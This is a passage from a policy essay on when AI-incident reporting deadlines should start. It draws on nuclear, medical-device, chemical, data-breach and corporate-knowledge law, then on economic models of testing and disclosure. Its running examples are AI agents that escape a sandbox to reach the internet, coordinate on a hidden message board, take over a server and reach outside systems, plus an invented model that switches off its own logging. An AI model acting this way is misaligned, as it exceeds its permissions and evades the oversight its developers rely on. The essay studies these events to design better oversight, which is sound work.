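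For AI failures, opening an incident ticket would be a better trigger for the deadline than completing one, because software records the time and an engineer can't delay the clock by leaving a field empty. An engineer could still delay it by putting off opening the ticket, but that wouldn't delay a clock like the FTC's.

### Where the nuclear duty to look comes from

Part 21 mostly deals with what happens after someone finds a deviation. The duty to look for one comes from separate quality-assurance rules, Appendix B, which require companies to identify and correct problems promptly and to inspect the parts they buy. Reactor operators owe this duty directly, and they impose it on their suppliers by contract and audit those suppliers. The NRC doesn't formally review most suppliers' programmes.

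Part 21 does contain one search duty. Some companies test ordinary commercial parts and approve them for safety-related use in nuclear plants. The NRC can take action against such a company for failing to identify and evaluate deviations, as well as for failing to report them. An AI law could likewise treat a missed log review and a late report as separate violations.

When the two duties are in separate rules, a regulator can weaken one without changing the other. The NRC has proposed letting licensees opt for new quality-assurance standards, and the American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* describes a new appendix of "streamlined" criteria. Power Magazine dates the proposal to 1 July 2026 and doesn't list Part 21 among the rules that would change. If the new standards required less inspection, companies would find fewer deviations, and the reporting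 clock would start less often even if Part 21 stayed the same.

### What AI developers already have to do

Several AI rules and promises already include part of a duty to search. The table relies on METR's comparison for the European code and the two state laws.

| Source of the duty | What the developer must do | Who checks or receives the results |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Track and document serious incidents; bring in outside evaluators for new frontier models, and at least every six months for the most capable ones | European AI Office |
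| EU AI Act, Article 72 | Collect and analyse data on how high-risk systems perform in use | National authorities |
| Illinois SB 315 | Hire an independent auditor every year, from 2028 | The auditor; two state offices receive a redacted report |
| California SB 53 | Summarise its assessments of internal-use risk, normally every three months | California Office of Emergency Services |
| Pledges by Anthropic and OpenAI | Let outside evaluators work inside the company | The evaluators |

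The European code comes closest to a full search duty. It recommends giving outside evaluators at least 20 business days with a model before release, and says they should have enough computing power, staff and information to do the job. But a developer can release a new model without them if it counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, and the developer may not know whether it is until somebody has tested it. Tests every six months may also reveal what a model could do, but unlike log review, they won't show that an agent has already entered a government website.

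Article 72 covers *post-market monitoring*, which means tracking a product after it reaches customers. Once the Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, providers will have to follow a written plan for gathering data throughout a system's lifetime. This suits software that screens job applicants, because customers can report problems, but it would do little for a model that only its developer uses.

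The Illinois audit has sensible protections for its independence. The auditor must be competent in frontier model safety and have no financial interest in the developer, and its fee can't depend on what it finds. But METR describes the audit as procedural, because the auditor checks whether the developer wrote, published and followed its own safety framework, not whether its models are safe. If the developer commits to reviewing agent logs weekly, the auditor must check that it did, but if the developer commits only to monitoring models "as appropriate", almost any amount of monitoring will pass. Illinois could make its audit much stronger by requiring every framework to state which logs the developer reviews, how often and by what method.

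In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI would match the commitment. An embedded evaluator can read this week's logs and question the engineers who wrote them, while an annual auditor may see the records months later. In late June, an embedded evaluator at OpenAI might have recognised the importance of the agents' message board before the company's leaders had heard of it. But the evaluator would have needed to be able to read logs without asking permission and take concerns to the leaders or the authorities. A law could guarantee both, even if a company changed the terms of its voluntary pledge.

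### Objections to a search duty

One objection is that prescribed tests become outdated. If a statute had named a particular hacking test in 2026, developers might still have to run it in 2028, even if every new model passed it and the results were no longer informative. The nuclear quality rules offer little help here because they let each company design a programme that suits what it sells. This flexibility has a drawback, since the NRC's staff found that programmes varied between suppliers and that inspections often turned up deficiencies in how companies evaluated and reported problems.

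Nuclear inspectors can also check a part against its purchase order, which specifies how thick a valve should be. No document specifies everything a frontier model should do. But a developer decides which networks and accounts an agent may use, and an agent that goes beyond them has deviated from a written requirement. A statute could therefore require developers to review their logs for such deviations, and that requirement should remain useful as models change. The statute could leave the choice of tests to a regulator that can update the list.

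Another worry is that auditors will only confirm that somebody marked the logs as reviewed, and so learn very little. They could repeat part of the review, but this is difficult because incidents are rare. If one run in a million contained a break-in, a random sample of 10,000 runs would have about a 1% chance of including one. For a 95% chance, the auditor would need about three million runs. It would be more efficient to scan all the logs with a separate monitor and read the runs it flagged. For this, the auditor would need access to the full logs and enough computing power to process them.

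The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Implementation of 10 CFR Part 21* (2011) found that the agency's routine inspections of power plants didn't cover defect reporting. The NRC had not fined a plant operator for a lapse in this reporting for at least eight years. It had inspectors stationed at the plants, much as AI companies might have embedded evaluators, but nothing in their inspection programme prompted them to check defect reporting, and some shared the operators' mistaken view of the rule. These findings don't establish whether regular audits would have worked, because nobody was checking compliance. They suggest, however, that embedded evaluators need a list of things they must examine.

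The nuclear experience is most relevant to the objection that a developer could use a passed audit as an excuse. In 1991 the NRC tried to reduce duplicate reports by letting plant operators satisfy Part 21 through separate event-reporting rules. Those rules mainly cover cases in which a plant has lost a safety function, while Part 21 also covers parts that could cause such a loss. If a manufacturing defect breaks one of a plant's two safety pumps, the other pump still works, so there may be no event to report. But another plant may have bought the same model for both of its pumps, and the defect could disable them both.

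Many operators concluded that complying with the event rules was enough. The auditors found that the operators of at least 28% of the country's reactors didn't normally report a defect unless the event rules also required it. NRC staff identified 24 event reports from a ten-month period that described possible Part 21 defects the operators hadn't reported as such. In these cases the plants had found the faulty parts, but they treated compliance with the event rules as a reason not to report under Part 21.

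An AI developer could reason in the same way after a clean audit. A legislature can prevent this by stating that passing an audit doesn't satisfy the duty to report and doesn't by itself prove that the developer searched properly. American courts usually take a similar approach in negligence cases, treating compliance with a safety regulation as evidence of reasonable care but rarely as conclusive proof.

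The statement wouldn't help if a developer did every search the law required and still missed the fault, because the developer would owe no penalty for the time before discovery. This limitation seems worth accepting to avoid arguments about searches that never took place, as long as the required search would find most serious faults and skipping it would cost a developer more than doing it.

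## Whose knowledge counts, and how certain it must be

Even with a search duty, the reporting clock starts when the company discovers the failure, so the law has to define discovery for a company with thousands of employees. It must specify whose knowledge counts as the company's and how sure that person has to be. These choices can shift the start of an actual-knowledge clock by weeks on the same facts.

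### Any employee, or one who understands

American rules on medical devices count the knowledge of the widest group of people. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within 30 days of becoming aware of them. Under the FDA's *Medical Device Reporting for Manufacturers* (2016), a manufacturer becomes aware when any employee learns information that reasonably suggests a reportable event. The 30 days can therefore start when a receptionist takes a call about an infusion pump that stopped and killed a patient.

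The same rules set a five-day deadline for events that need urgent action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health, but fewer employees' knowledge starts the clock. The employee must supervise people with regulatory, scientific or technical responsibilities, or have duties related to collecting and reporting such events. This division seems sensible, because a receptionist can pass on a complaint but can't judge whether a product needs urgent repair.

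The Toxic Substances Control Act is in between. Section 8(e) requires companies that make, process or distribute a chemical to report information that reasonably supports the conclusion that it presents a substantial risk. Guidance from 2003 by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) treats a company as having the information once any officer or employee "capable of appreciating the significance" of it obtains it. The company then usually has 30 days to report. The 30 days don't start when a cleaner sees a table of tumour counts on a desk, but they do start when a toxicologist reads it, even if the toxicologist dismisses it, because the test is what the employee was capable of understanding.

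Under a note in the guidance, knowledge includes not only what a person actually knows but also information that a prudent person in the same position could reasonably be expected to have (constructive knowledge). A company could challenge that note in court, since EPA accepts that only the duty to report is binding, not the guidance.

Under both agencies' rules, the reporting period would probably have started when an OpenAI team saw unauthorised internet access around 26 May, and a 30-day period would have ended on 25 June. Under EPA's wording, but not the device rule, OpenAI could argue that nobody on that team was capable of appreciating what they saw, since the company says that recognising its agents' behaviour as an incident could take specialists from several teams. This argument is weak for the internet access, which the sandbox was supposed to prevent, but more plausible for the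 agents' messages. According to OpenAI, the message of 12 May that preceded the message board only asked whether another agent could upload a missing file.

EPA's guidance has another feature that AI laws lack. Employees who can appreciate the significance of the information must report it themselves. A company can relieve them of this duty by publishing an internal procedure that specifies what they must pass on, and to whom. It must then tell them in writing whether it reported the matter to EPA and, if it didn't, remind them that they can. Under a rule like this, somebody at OpenAI would have had to decide whether to report and write back to the May team with the decision.

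### Adding up what several people know

Sometimes no single employee knows enough to recognize an incident. Suppose the engineer in the invented case sees the gap in the log on 20 May but thinks a disk has failed. A colleague on another team has known since 1 May that the model can run the command that stops logging, but hasn't heard about the gap. Together they know enough to recognize the incident, but neither has any reason to report it.

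In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), the First Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered whether a company knows the sum of such facts. Banks had to report any cash transaction above $10,000 within 15 days. On 31 occasions in 1983 and 1984, a customer, James McDonough, handed a teller several cheques, each for less than $10,000, and received a single payment of more than $10,000. The bank reported none of these withdrawals until after it received a grand jury subpoena.

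The trial judge told the jury that if one employee knew one part of the reporting requirement, another knew a second part and another a third, the bank knew them all. The bank objected that the jury could then convict it merely for having poor internal communications. The appeals court approved the instruction and upheld all 31 convictions. It reasoned that large companies divide knowledge among their staff and shouldn't be able to plead innocence just because no one person had combined that knowledge.

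The case supports adding up employees' knowledge less than it seems to. A teller testified that one of the head tellers, Patricia Murphy, knew that McDonough's withdrawals were reportable and once chose not to report because he was "a good customer". The bank was therefore responsible through Murphy, even without adding up what the others knew. The jury acquitted Murphy of aiding the bank's failure to report. The judge's example also concerned knowledge of the law, whereas OpenAI's staff knew different pieces of the facts.

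Other courts have been less willing to combine what different employees know. *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics* (Nyquist, Bronstein and Woldemichael, 2026) describes a 2010 case about false claims for government money, in which the federal appeals court in Washington rejected collective knowledge on the grounds that it made companies liable for "a type of loose constructive knowledge" that the statute didn't cover. In 2015, a judge refused to dismiss charges against the utility PG&E even though prosecutors had told the grand jury to consider the actions of all the company's employees. At the trial, though, the judge told the jury that PG&E had acted wilfully only if a particular employee had. Justice Department officials said in 2025 that they wanted to move away from theories of collective knowledge.

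Much of this resistance concerns intent, but a developer that discovers an incident and doesn't report it in time is late whatever its motives. Nyquist and colleagues note that courts have been more open to collective knowledge when a regulation required the company to do something specific. In a 1974 case, for instance, a trucking company's employees between them knew about breaches of safety rules, and the company did nothing. A duty to report AI incidents is closer to that kind of regulation than to a law against fraud. California's attorney general, who enforces SB 53, also isn't bound by the Justice Department's priorities.

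The Washington court's objection still seems right as a description. The invented developer would have known about the incident on 20 May if its two employees had talked, and a rule that treats it as knowing anyway is a constructive-knowledge rule, though a modest one. An advantage of this rule is that the date comes from records, because the clock starts when the last necessary fact reaches someone at the company. But at a company that runs billions of tests, a lawyer with hindsight could piece together many incidents from facts that nobody had reason to connect.

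A legislature that wants the deadline to start when a company actually knows of a failure should probably count each employee's knowledge separately, except when the company has deliberately divided information among its staff. According to Nyquist and colleagues, courts are already reluctant to let companies escape liability that way.

### Certain of what?

The person whose knowledge counts must also be certain enough for the deadline to start. Under the European Data Protection Board's guidelines on the GDPR, the 72-hour reporting deadline starts when an organisation has a "reasonable degree of certainty" that a breach has compromised personal data. An organisation that hears of a possible breach may investigate for a short time before it counts as aware, but it must begin investigating promptly. If it loses a memory stick holding unencrypted data, it is aware when it realises that the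 stick is missing, even if it can't tell whether anyone has read the files.

The US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) uses a lower threshold. Companies in fields such as energy and health care must report within 72 hours after they "reasonably believe" that a serious cyber incident has occurred. In its 2024 proposed rule, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said that the preliminary analysis should normally take hours rather than days, and that it expected subject-matter experts rather than executives to form the belief. New York's law and the federal FRONTIER Act use similar words, so if courts read them the same way, a developer couldn't delay the start of the reporting period on the grounds that its leaders hadn't heard about the incident.

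Article 73 of the EU AI Act instead applies "reasonable likelihood" to the provider's judgment of whether its system *caused* the incident, which may already be public. The European code for general-purpose models makes a similar distinction. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a reasonable suspicion that the model was the cause is enough, at least for deaths and disruption of critical infrastructure. The device rule sets an even lower threshold, because it covers information that reasonably suggests a product *may* have contributed to a death.

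None of these phrases specifies a probability, so they don't form a precise scale, and two lawyers could easily disagree about whether "reasonable belief" needs more evidence than "reasonable likelihood." It probably matters more whether the person must be certain only that an incident happened or also that a particular model was involved. If a developer finds an incident in its own logs, the logs usually show which model was involved, so the developer learns both things together. But if a hospital's systems fail, everybody knows about the failure at once, while the developer may need weeks to find out whether its model was involved.

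### OpenAI's dates under each test

OpenAI says that on 5 and 6 July the leaders responsible for incidents still didn't know about the message board, or see why it mattered. Suppose a law had made three things reportable: an agent's unauthorised access to the internet, unauthorised coordination between agents, and an agent's takeover of the developer's own systems. The table gives the most likely starting date for each, though several are debatable.

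| Whose knowledge, and how certain | Internet access | Message board | Takeover of the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any employee; information reasonably suggests it (devices) | About 26 May | About 26 May | 27 June |
| An employee able to appreciate it; information reasonably supports it (chemicals) | About 26 May | 26 May or 27 June | 27 June or 5 July |
| A specialist; reasonable belief (CIRCIA) | About 26 May | 27 June | 5 July, perhaps 27 June |
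| The organisation; reasonable degree of certainty (GDPR) | About 26 May | 27 June | 5 July |
| The leaders responsible for incidents | Unclear, by 20 July | After 6 July, by 20 July | Probably 5 or 6 July |

The evidence responders saw on 27 June suggests that the server had been taken over but does not prove it. On 5 July they found a user account that nobody had authorised and add-ons that let agents run commands on the server, which left little doubt that it had been taken over.

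Whose knowledge counts can move the date for the message board by up to 55 days, while how certain they must be moves the date for the takeover by only about eight. Certainty matters less mostly because OpenAI's staff saw these things directly, and someone who watches an agent use the internet needs little investigation to be sure that it did. The company's statement about its leaders would be a strong defence under a rule that counts only leaders' knowledge, but nearly irrelevant under the other rules. The statement also covers only the message board. OpenAI told the maker of the server software about the flaw on 6 July, so its leaders would have trouble claiming that they hadn't heard about the takeover.

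Certainty mattered more for the intrusion at Hugging Face, because once Hugging Face had announced it, OpenAI only had to determine whether its own agents were responsible. OpenAI says it concluded on 20 July that the activity was "likely related", which is almost exactly Article 73's threshold. If the rule had required proof, the deadline might not have started running until OpenAI had reconstructed what the agents did.

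The FDA's five-day clock would presumably have started on Sunday 5 July. The responders had duties related to incidents, and they took the server offline that day, which suggests they thought the matter needed urgent action. The report would have been due five working days later, on Friday 10 July, the day before the intrusion began.

### Alerts that nobody opens

All of these rules assume that a person eventually sees something. AI developers increasingly use software for the first reading, and OpenAI's planned fixes include more monitoring of the reasoning its agents write as they work. Suppose the hypothetical developer had such a monitor and it flagged the 10 April transcript in which the model switched off its log, but the alert went into a queue and nobody opened it until 20 May.

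There is a good case that the company knew on 10 April, because it set up the monitor to notice such things on its behalf. If it had paid someone to read transcripts instead, that person's knowledge would have counted from the day of reading, and a company shouldn't gain 40 days by replacing the reader with software. Some existing rules also count information that a company has but hasn't read. Under EPA's guidance, the deadline starts when someone "comes into possession of or knows of" the information. When EPA revised its guidance on contamination in 2003, it exempted older data unless new information prompted a review, so that companies wouldn't have to search their files. It would hardly have needed that exemption if unread files never counted. Under the device rule, set out in eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?*, the deadline starts when a manufacturer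 receives information or otherwise becomes aware of it, and a letter in an unopened envelope has arguably been received.

The case against starts from the same texts. The FDA defines awareness by what an employee learns, and EPA asks for an employee who can appreciate the information. A monitor is not an employee. EPA also counts what a company's "agents" obtain, but in law an agent is a person or company acting for another, and a court is unlikely to extend the word to the software that caused the incident. An alert is also often just a score, and most alerts may be false. Suppose that 2% of a monitor's alerts are real incidents. Nobody could reasonably conclude from one unread alert that an incident had occurred. If 200 alerts are waiting, however, the chance that at least one is real is about 98%, assuming they are independent. The company then has excellent reason to think it has had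 an incident, but it has nothing to report because it can't yet say what happened or when.

Evidence that sits in the logs without any alert is a much easier case, and it should not count as knowledge. A developer's software records nearly everything its agents do, so if records were knowledge, the company would know about nearly every incident as it happened. OpenAI would have known about the Medicare access on 18 June, and its email to Services Australia would have been 81 days late under a 72-hour clock. That would be harsher than constructive knowledge, which requires that a diligent reader would have found the entry. The European Commission's reasons for its reporting template, as act legal summarises them, suggest using logs to preserve evidence instead. Evidence of an incident is often scattered or overwritten by the time the provider becomes aware of it, so providers should track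 and document relevant information beforehand and keep the documentation for at least five years. This reasoning distinguishes having evidence of an incident from being aware of it.

For alerts, a legislature could compromise by starting the clock when a person opens the alert or three days after the monitor raises it, whichever comes first. In the invented case, the clock would start on 13 April. With 15 days to report, the deadline would be 28 April, and the report of 18 June would be 51 days late. False alerts would not start the clock, because there would be no incident to report, but the developer would have to read the queue to find out which were false. The rule would not cover a developer without a monitor, so it would need to be paired with a duty to search for incidents.

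Some developers may also let a model review the alerts and close those it classifies as harmless, so that no person sees an alert about a real failure. If an engineer had closed that alert by mistake, the clock would have started under EPA's test, because she was capable of understanding it. It seems reasonable to treat the company the same way when it has given her decision to software. The argument is stronger if the software acts on the alert, for example by stopping the run, because the company has then responded to an event it claims not to know about.

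### How a company's own procedure sets the date

The stages of incident handling in OpenAI's governance framework work as follows:

1. Automated monitoring, an employee, a user, a regulator or the press brings it to the company's attention.
2. Staff assess whether it qualifies as an AI safety incident and how severe it is, and notify the appropriate teams.
3. Response teams contain it and investigate its root cause, scope and impact.
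4. The company analyses whether any law requires a report and, if so, gathers the information and sends it within the deadline.

The framework's section on incidents sets no time limit for any of these steps. If a law starts the reporting period when the developer determines that a reportable incident has occurred, the period starts at the fourth step, and OpenAI decides how long the first three take. If any employee's awareness is enough, the period starts at the first or second step, and the rest of the procedure has to fit within it.

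California's law uses the word "discovering", and OpenAI's own use of that word may weaken an argument that the deadline starts late. The framework refers to potential incidents "discovered by both internal and external actors", which staff then triage and investigate. It also lists automated monitoring among the ways the company may detect one. A prosecutor could argue from this that discovery comes before triage and doesn't always need a person. OpenAI would answer that the framework describes *potential* incidents, and that nobody can discover a critical safety incident until they know it is one.

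Hospitals and clinics have a similar choice under the device rules, which generally give them ten working days to report. In *Medical Device Reporting in Ambulatory Care*, the patient-safety organisation ECRI explains that a facility could count itself as aware from either the day its reporting manager receives an internal report or the day the facility hears the results of an investigation. ECRI considers the later date useful when it isn't clear whether the device caused the harm. That may be fair to the facility, but two clinics with identical incidents could have deadlines weeks apart because their policies differ.

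An AI developer could also write the later date into its framework. That definition wouldn't bind the state, but it would determine when reports arrived unless somebody challenged it. The regulator might not notice. According to act legal's list, a European initial report includes the dates the incident began and ended but not the date the provider became aware of it.

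## How the choice of clock changes how hard a developer looks

A developer decides how much information its staff gather, as well as how they pass it on. Searching for faults costs money, and under an actual-knowledge clock, finding one creates a duty to report. Arnold and Llerena worry that developers may skip risk assessments for this reason. Since the 1980s, economists have studied how hard firms choose to look for problems, mostly in cases of unsafe products, pollution and corporate crime.

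### Why a duty to disclose can discourage testing

Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, found that a seller who can test its product before selling it would fail to test and disclose the result only if the law made disclosure mandatory. Testing costs nothing in their model, so when disclosure is voluntary, buyers assume that a silent seller has tested and is hiding a bad result. The seller therefore does better by publishing even a mediocre result. If the law forces sellers to publish whatever they find, buyers take silence to mean only that the seller hasn't tested, and they don't hold it against the product.

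*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) models many firms that each sell a different product and can pay for a test to learn how much harm it will cause. Buyers bear the harm. They know how harmful products are on average, but can't see whether a particular firm has tested. A firm tests if the result is worth more to it than the test costs.

Let π(h) be a firm's profit when buyers expect harm h, and let E stand for an average. Under mandatory disclosure, a test is worth

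E[π(h)] − π(E[h]),

which is the average profit after publishing the result, minus the profit when buyers assume average harm. Under voluntary disclosure, a firm publishes only if its product turns out to be safer than buyers assume a silent firm's product to be. If buyers assume a harm of H for silent firms, a test is worth the average of π(h) − π(H), with every result worse than H counted as zero.

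A test is always worth more to a firm under voluntary disclosure, because the firm can hide a bad result and because a firm that doesn't test earns less when buyers suspect it of hiding one. Mandatory disclosure therefore reveals more information from firms that have tested, but fewer firms test. Polinsky and Shavell show that society can be better off under either rule. In a simple case with a straight-line demand curve, a test under mandatory disclosure is worth half as much to the firm as to society, so firms skip some tests that would have been worthwhile for society.

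In their model, the problem disappears under strict liability, where a firm pays for all the harm its product does, however careful it was. Buyers then expect full compensation and don't care about the risk, so a bad result doesn't reduce sales. The problem comes back under negligence rules, because firms that take the required care never have to pay for the harm.

These models deal with lost sales, while an AI developer reports to a state office and the victim may be a bystander such as Services Australia. But a report can lead to lawsuits, investigations and a delayed release, which give a developer the same reason not to look for failures. Polinsky and Shavell observe that if the government could perfectly regulate testing, it should require disclosure too, because firms couldn't respond by testing less. They doubt that regulators know enough to regulate testing that well. American rules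 require bicycle manufacturers to test brakes with a 150-pound rider, but not with a heavier rider or for how long the brake cables last.

Less searching isn't always a loss. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, found that people spend too much on gathering information when they can keep it to themselves, and that mandatory disclosure is desirable for sellers. Some of this information is foreknowledge that helps whoever has it but creates nothing of value. Information about a dangerous fault is more useful because the developer can repair the fault, so excessive searching seems a smaller worry here.

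### Reporting what one already knows

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, analysed the decision whether to report, which is separate from the decision whether to look. In their basic model, an authority checks people with probability p and fines those it catches an amount s. Anyone who confesses pays r instead. People confess if r is no more than ps, so if the fine is $10 million and the chance of getting caught is 20%, they will pay up to $2 million to confess. Setting r equal to ps leaves deterrence unchanged, because offenders expect to pay the same either way, and the authority no longer has to pay to check those who confess.

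Kaplow and Shavell thought the discounts for confessing were often too small in practice, and argued that they should be larger when the authorities have little evidence. By that logic, OpenAI deserved more credit for telling Services Australia about the Medicare access than for contacting Hugging Face, which had already found the intrusion.

The model assumes that people know what they have done. Its authors mention exceptions, such as a firm that doesn't realise a chemical it uses is a regulated toxin, but for AI developers, not knowing may be the usual case. A lower penalty for confessing will get a developer to report what it already knows. It encourages the developer to look for failures only indirectly, by reducing the penalty for any it finds and reports.

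### When detection creates liability

American companies are generally liable for crimes their employees commit at work, so a compliance department that uncovers a crime may help prosecutors convict the company. *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (Arlen, 1994) drew attention to this problem, and *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) proposed a solution. Corporate Crime Reporter's *NYU Law Professor Jennifer Arlen on Corporate Crime and Prosecutorial Discretion* credits the two articles with paving the way for agreements under which American prosecutors defer or drop charges against companies.

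Arlen and Kraakman distinguish preventive measures from policing measures. Preventive measures, such as tight controls on cash, make misconduct harder or less profitable. Policing measures, such as monitoring and investigation, make punishment more likely. Strict liability usually works well for prevention, because the company knows better than a court which controls are worth their cost. However, it can discourage policing. Monitoring saves the company money by deterring some misconduct, but it also exposes the company to penalties for the rest. If those penalties exceed the savings, the company monitors less.

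They therefore favour a high penalty, reduced if the company has monitored, investigated and reported as the law requires. A company that did all three would still pay the harm divided by the probability of detection. For misconduct that does $5 million of harm and is detected one time in four, that is $20 million. Without this remaining penalty, the company would ignore the harm when deciding how much business to do.

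The argument for a duty to monitor may be stronger for AI than for employees. In Arlen and Kraakman's theory, a company benefits from monitoring partly because employees who fear being caught and fired behave better. A developer can't threaten a model with dismissal in the same way. After finding a fault, the developer has to retrain or restrict the model, which may mean delaying a product, so it could gain less from monitoring while still risking as much.

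Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000), in *Environmental Self-Auditing*, treated the problem as getting companies to test for violations and then correct them. They concluded that the fine for a violation should depend on how hard the company had investigated. Regulators often can't observe that effort and have to rely on indirect signs. With AI agents they could observe more of it, because a developer's software can record how many runs its staff or monitors have reviewed.

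Laube and Böhme (2016), in *The Economics of Mandatory Security Breach Reporting to Authorities*, applied similar reasoning to computer security. In their model, auditors can find a breach that a company hasn't reported but can't tell whether the company concealed it or didn't know about it, so a fine for unreported breaches punishes both. They found that even under optimistic assumptions about the benefits of reporting, it might be difficult to set a fine at which the law did any good overall. An AI regulator could reduce this difficulty by requiring developers to record who opened each alert and when.

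### An illustration with one fault

The following figures are invented. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of having a serious fault. A search costs $1 million and always finds the fault. If nobody searches, a fault eventually costs the developer $20 million in repairs, lost business and lawsuits. If the developer finds the fault and reports it, it costs $30 million, perhaps because the report triggers an investigation and delays a release.

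Under an actual-knowledge clock, searching costs $1 million plus a 10% chance of $30 million, or $4 million on average. Not searching costs a 10% chance of $20 million, or $2 million. A developer that cared only about money would not search. Any of three changes would make it at least as cheap to search:

- A constructive-knowledge penalty of $40 million for a fault that the developer should have found, if officials can prove the case half the time.
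- A cut in the cost of reporting from $30 million to $10 million.
- A penalty of $2 million for not searching, if audits always catch a missed search.

The penalty for not searching is much smaller because the developer pays it every time it skips the search. It pays the constructive-knowledge penalty only one time in 20, when there was a fault and officials prove that it should have known. Each penalty has to equal the $2 million gap divided by the chance of paying it. If audits caught only one skipped search in four, the penalty for not searching would have to be $8 million, still a fifth of the constructive-knowledge penalty.

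### What the present fines could do

If California used a constructive-knowledge clock with its current maximum fine of $1 million per violation, the fine would add only $50,000 to the average cost of not searching. The fine would have to be 40 times larger to change the developer's decision.

A penalty for not searching would come much closer. The $2 million in the illustration is above the maximum for a first violation in California, New York and Illinois, but below New York's $3 million maximum for later violations. Where the maximum is $1 million, a legislature could treat each missed monthly review as a separate violation, so two missed reviews would bring the total to $2 million.

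The federal bill and the EU rules both start the clock only once the developer has some actual knowledge of a failure, so their large fines do little to make an ignorant developer look for one. The bill's daily fines would reach $40 million after 40 days, and the EU's maximum of 3% of worldwide turnover is $150 million for a developer with a turnover of $5 billion.

The states also can't make reporting much cheaper by waiving fines, because a developer that finds a fault and reports it on time owes no fine for lateness. Most of its $30 million cost would come from lawsuits, lost business and delays. A legislature would have to reduce those, for example by keeping reports confidential or barring their use as evidence in lawsuits. Arnold and Llerena make the related point that voluntary disclosure brings more scrutiny to open companies than to uncooperative ones.

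So far, the developer in the illustration has reported whatever it found. Suppose it could instead repair the fault quietly for $5 million. Even if California always caught it and fined it $1 million, searching and keeping quiet would cost $1.6 million on average, less than not searching. A high enough fine for concealment would stop the developer from searching rather than make it report. If concealment comes to light half the time, Kaplow and Shavell's condition implies that getting caught must cost the developer at least $50 million before it will report, because reporting costs $25 million more than a quiet repair. But once getting caught costs more than $10 million, the developer does better by not searching at all. The higher fine then makes matters worse, because the developer no longer finds a fault it would have repaired.

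Dahm, González and Porteiro (2018), in *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules*, found the same tension in a formal model, where stricter enforcement reduces selective reporting but also discourages the search for information. A real developer has other reasons not to conceal a fault, including conscience and the risk that an employee will expose it. Still, the model's result seems like a good reason not to raise the penalties for late reporting unless the law also requires developers to search for faults.

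### Changing the assumptions

The table changes one assumption at a time. Amounts are in millions of dollars, and the last three columns give the size of each remedy at which searching costs the same as not searching.

| Assumption | Cost of searching | Cost of not searching | Constructive-knowledge penalty needed | Reporting must cost at most | Missed-search penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
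| Original figures | 4.0 | 2.0 | 40 | 10 | 2.0 |
| Fault probability is 1% | 1.3 | 0.2 | 220 | Impossible | 1.1 |
| Fault probability is 50% | 16.0 | 10.0 | 24 | 18 | 6.0 |
| Search finds half of faults | 3.5 | 2.0 | 30 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Unfound fault costs $60 million | 4.0 | 6.0 | None | No cut needed | None |

A constructive-knowledge penalty works worst for rare faults. If only one model in 100 has the fault, the penalty must be $220 million, because the developer almost never has to pay it. Making reporting cheaper doesn't help. The search costs $1 million and the developer's expected loss from not searching is only $200,000, so it would be better off not searching even if reporting were free. The search may still be worthwhile for everyone else. If the fault would do $500 million of damage to other people, a search that let the developer prevent it would save them $5 million on average.

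An imperfect search is slightly more attractive to this developer than a perfect one, because missing a fault costs it $10 million less than finding it. The $30 million penalty in that row assumes that courts excuse a developer that searched properly and found nothing. If courts were just as likely to penalise that developer as one that never searched, the penalty would have to be $60 million. A developer that expects courts to penalise it wrongly after a proper search has less reason to pay for one.

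The table also doesn't show the main weakness of the missed-search penalty. Suppose the developer can run a token search that costs $100,000 and finds 1% of faults. The developer's average cost is then about $2.1 million, hardly more than without a search and much less than with a good one. If the auditor accepts the token search, the developer will choose it. The $2 million penalty is therefore enough only if auditors can recognise a poor search as well as a missing one. A constructive-knowledge penalty can in principle reach a developer that ran a token search, because a diligent developer would have done better. This is probably the best economic argument for keeping some version of that penalty alongside a search duty.

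The risk of a large loss of reputation can remove the problem without a new law. If an unfound fault would cost the developer more than $40 million, it pays to search even under an actual-knowledge clock. This works only if the public treats a developer that missed a fault more harshly than one that reported it. If customers leave either way, adding $40 million to the cost of a fault whether or not the developer finds it, searching costs $8 million and not searching costs $6 million, so not searching is still $2 million cheaper. Reputation also works poorly for faults that outsiders are unlikely to notice or trace to the developer. By its own account, OpenAI learned of the Medicare access only from its own review.

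### Looking late

A constructive-knowledge clock can also discourage a developer from searching once it has missed the date by which it should have looked. Suppose the developer in the illustration skipped its search in the spring and is deciding in the autumn whether to go back through its logs, and the law now includes the $40 million constructive-knowledge penalty. If the developer finds the fault, its own report will more or less prove that the deadline has passed, so the discovery costs it $30 million plus the full penalty, or $70 million. If it doesn't look, a fault costs it $20 million plus a 50% chance of the penalty, or an expected $40 million in total.

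With a 10% chance of a fault, looking late costs $8 million on average and not looking costs $4 million. The penalty has widened the gap from $2 million to $4 million, so a penalty chosen to make the developer search on time makes it *less* willing to search late. OpenAI's review of billions of runs after the Hugging Face affair was a late search. If each old incident it found had carried a large fine, the company's lawyers would have had a strong argument for a narrower review.

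Fines that grow with each day of delay could make this better or worse. They give the developer a reason to end the delay quickly, but they also increase the amount it owes if it confesses. It would be more reliable to waive the penalty for old incidents that a developer finds in its own review and reports promptly. In the illustration, this brings the cost of looking late back down to $4 million, the same as not looking. A developer might then postpone its searches and rely on the waiver, so the law should still penalise the missed review.

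### Penalty relief for environmental violations

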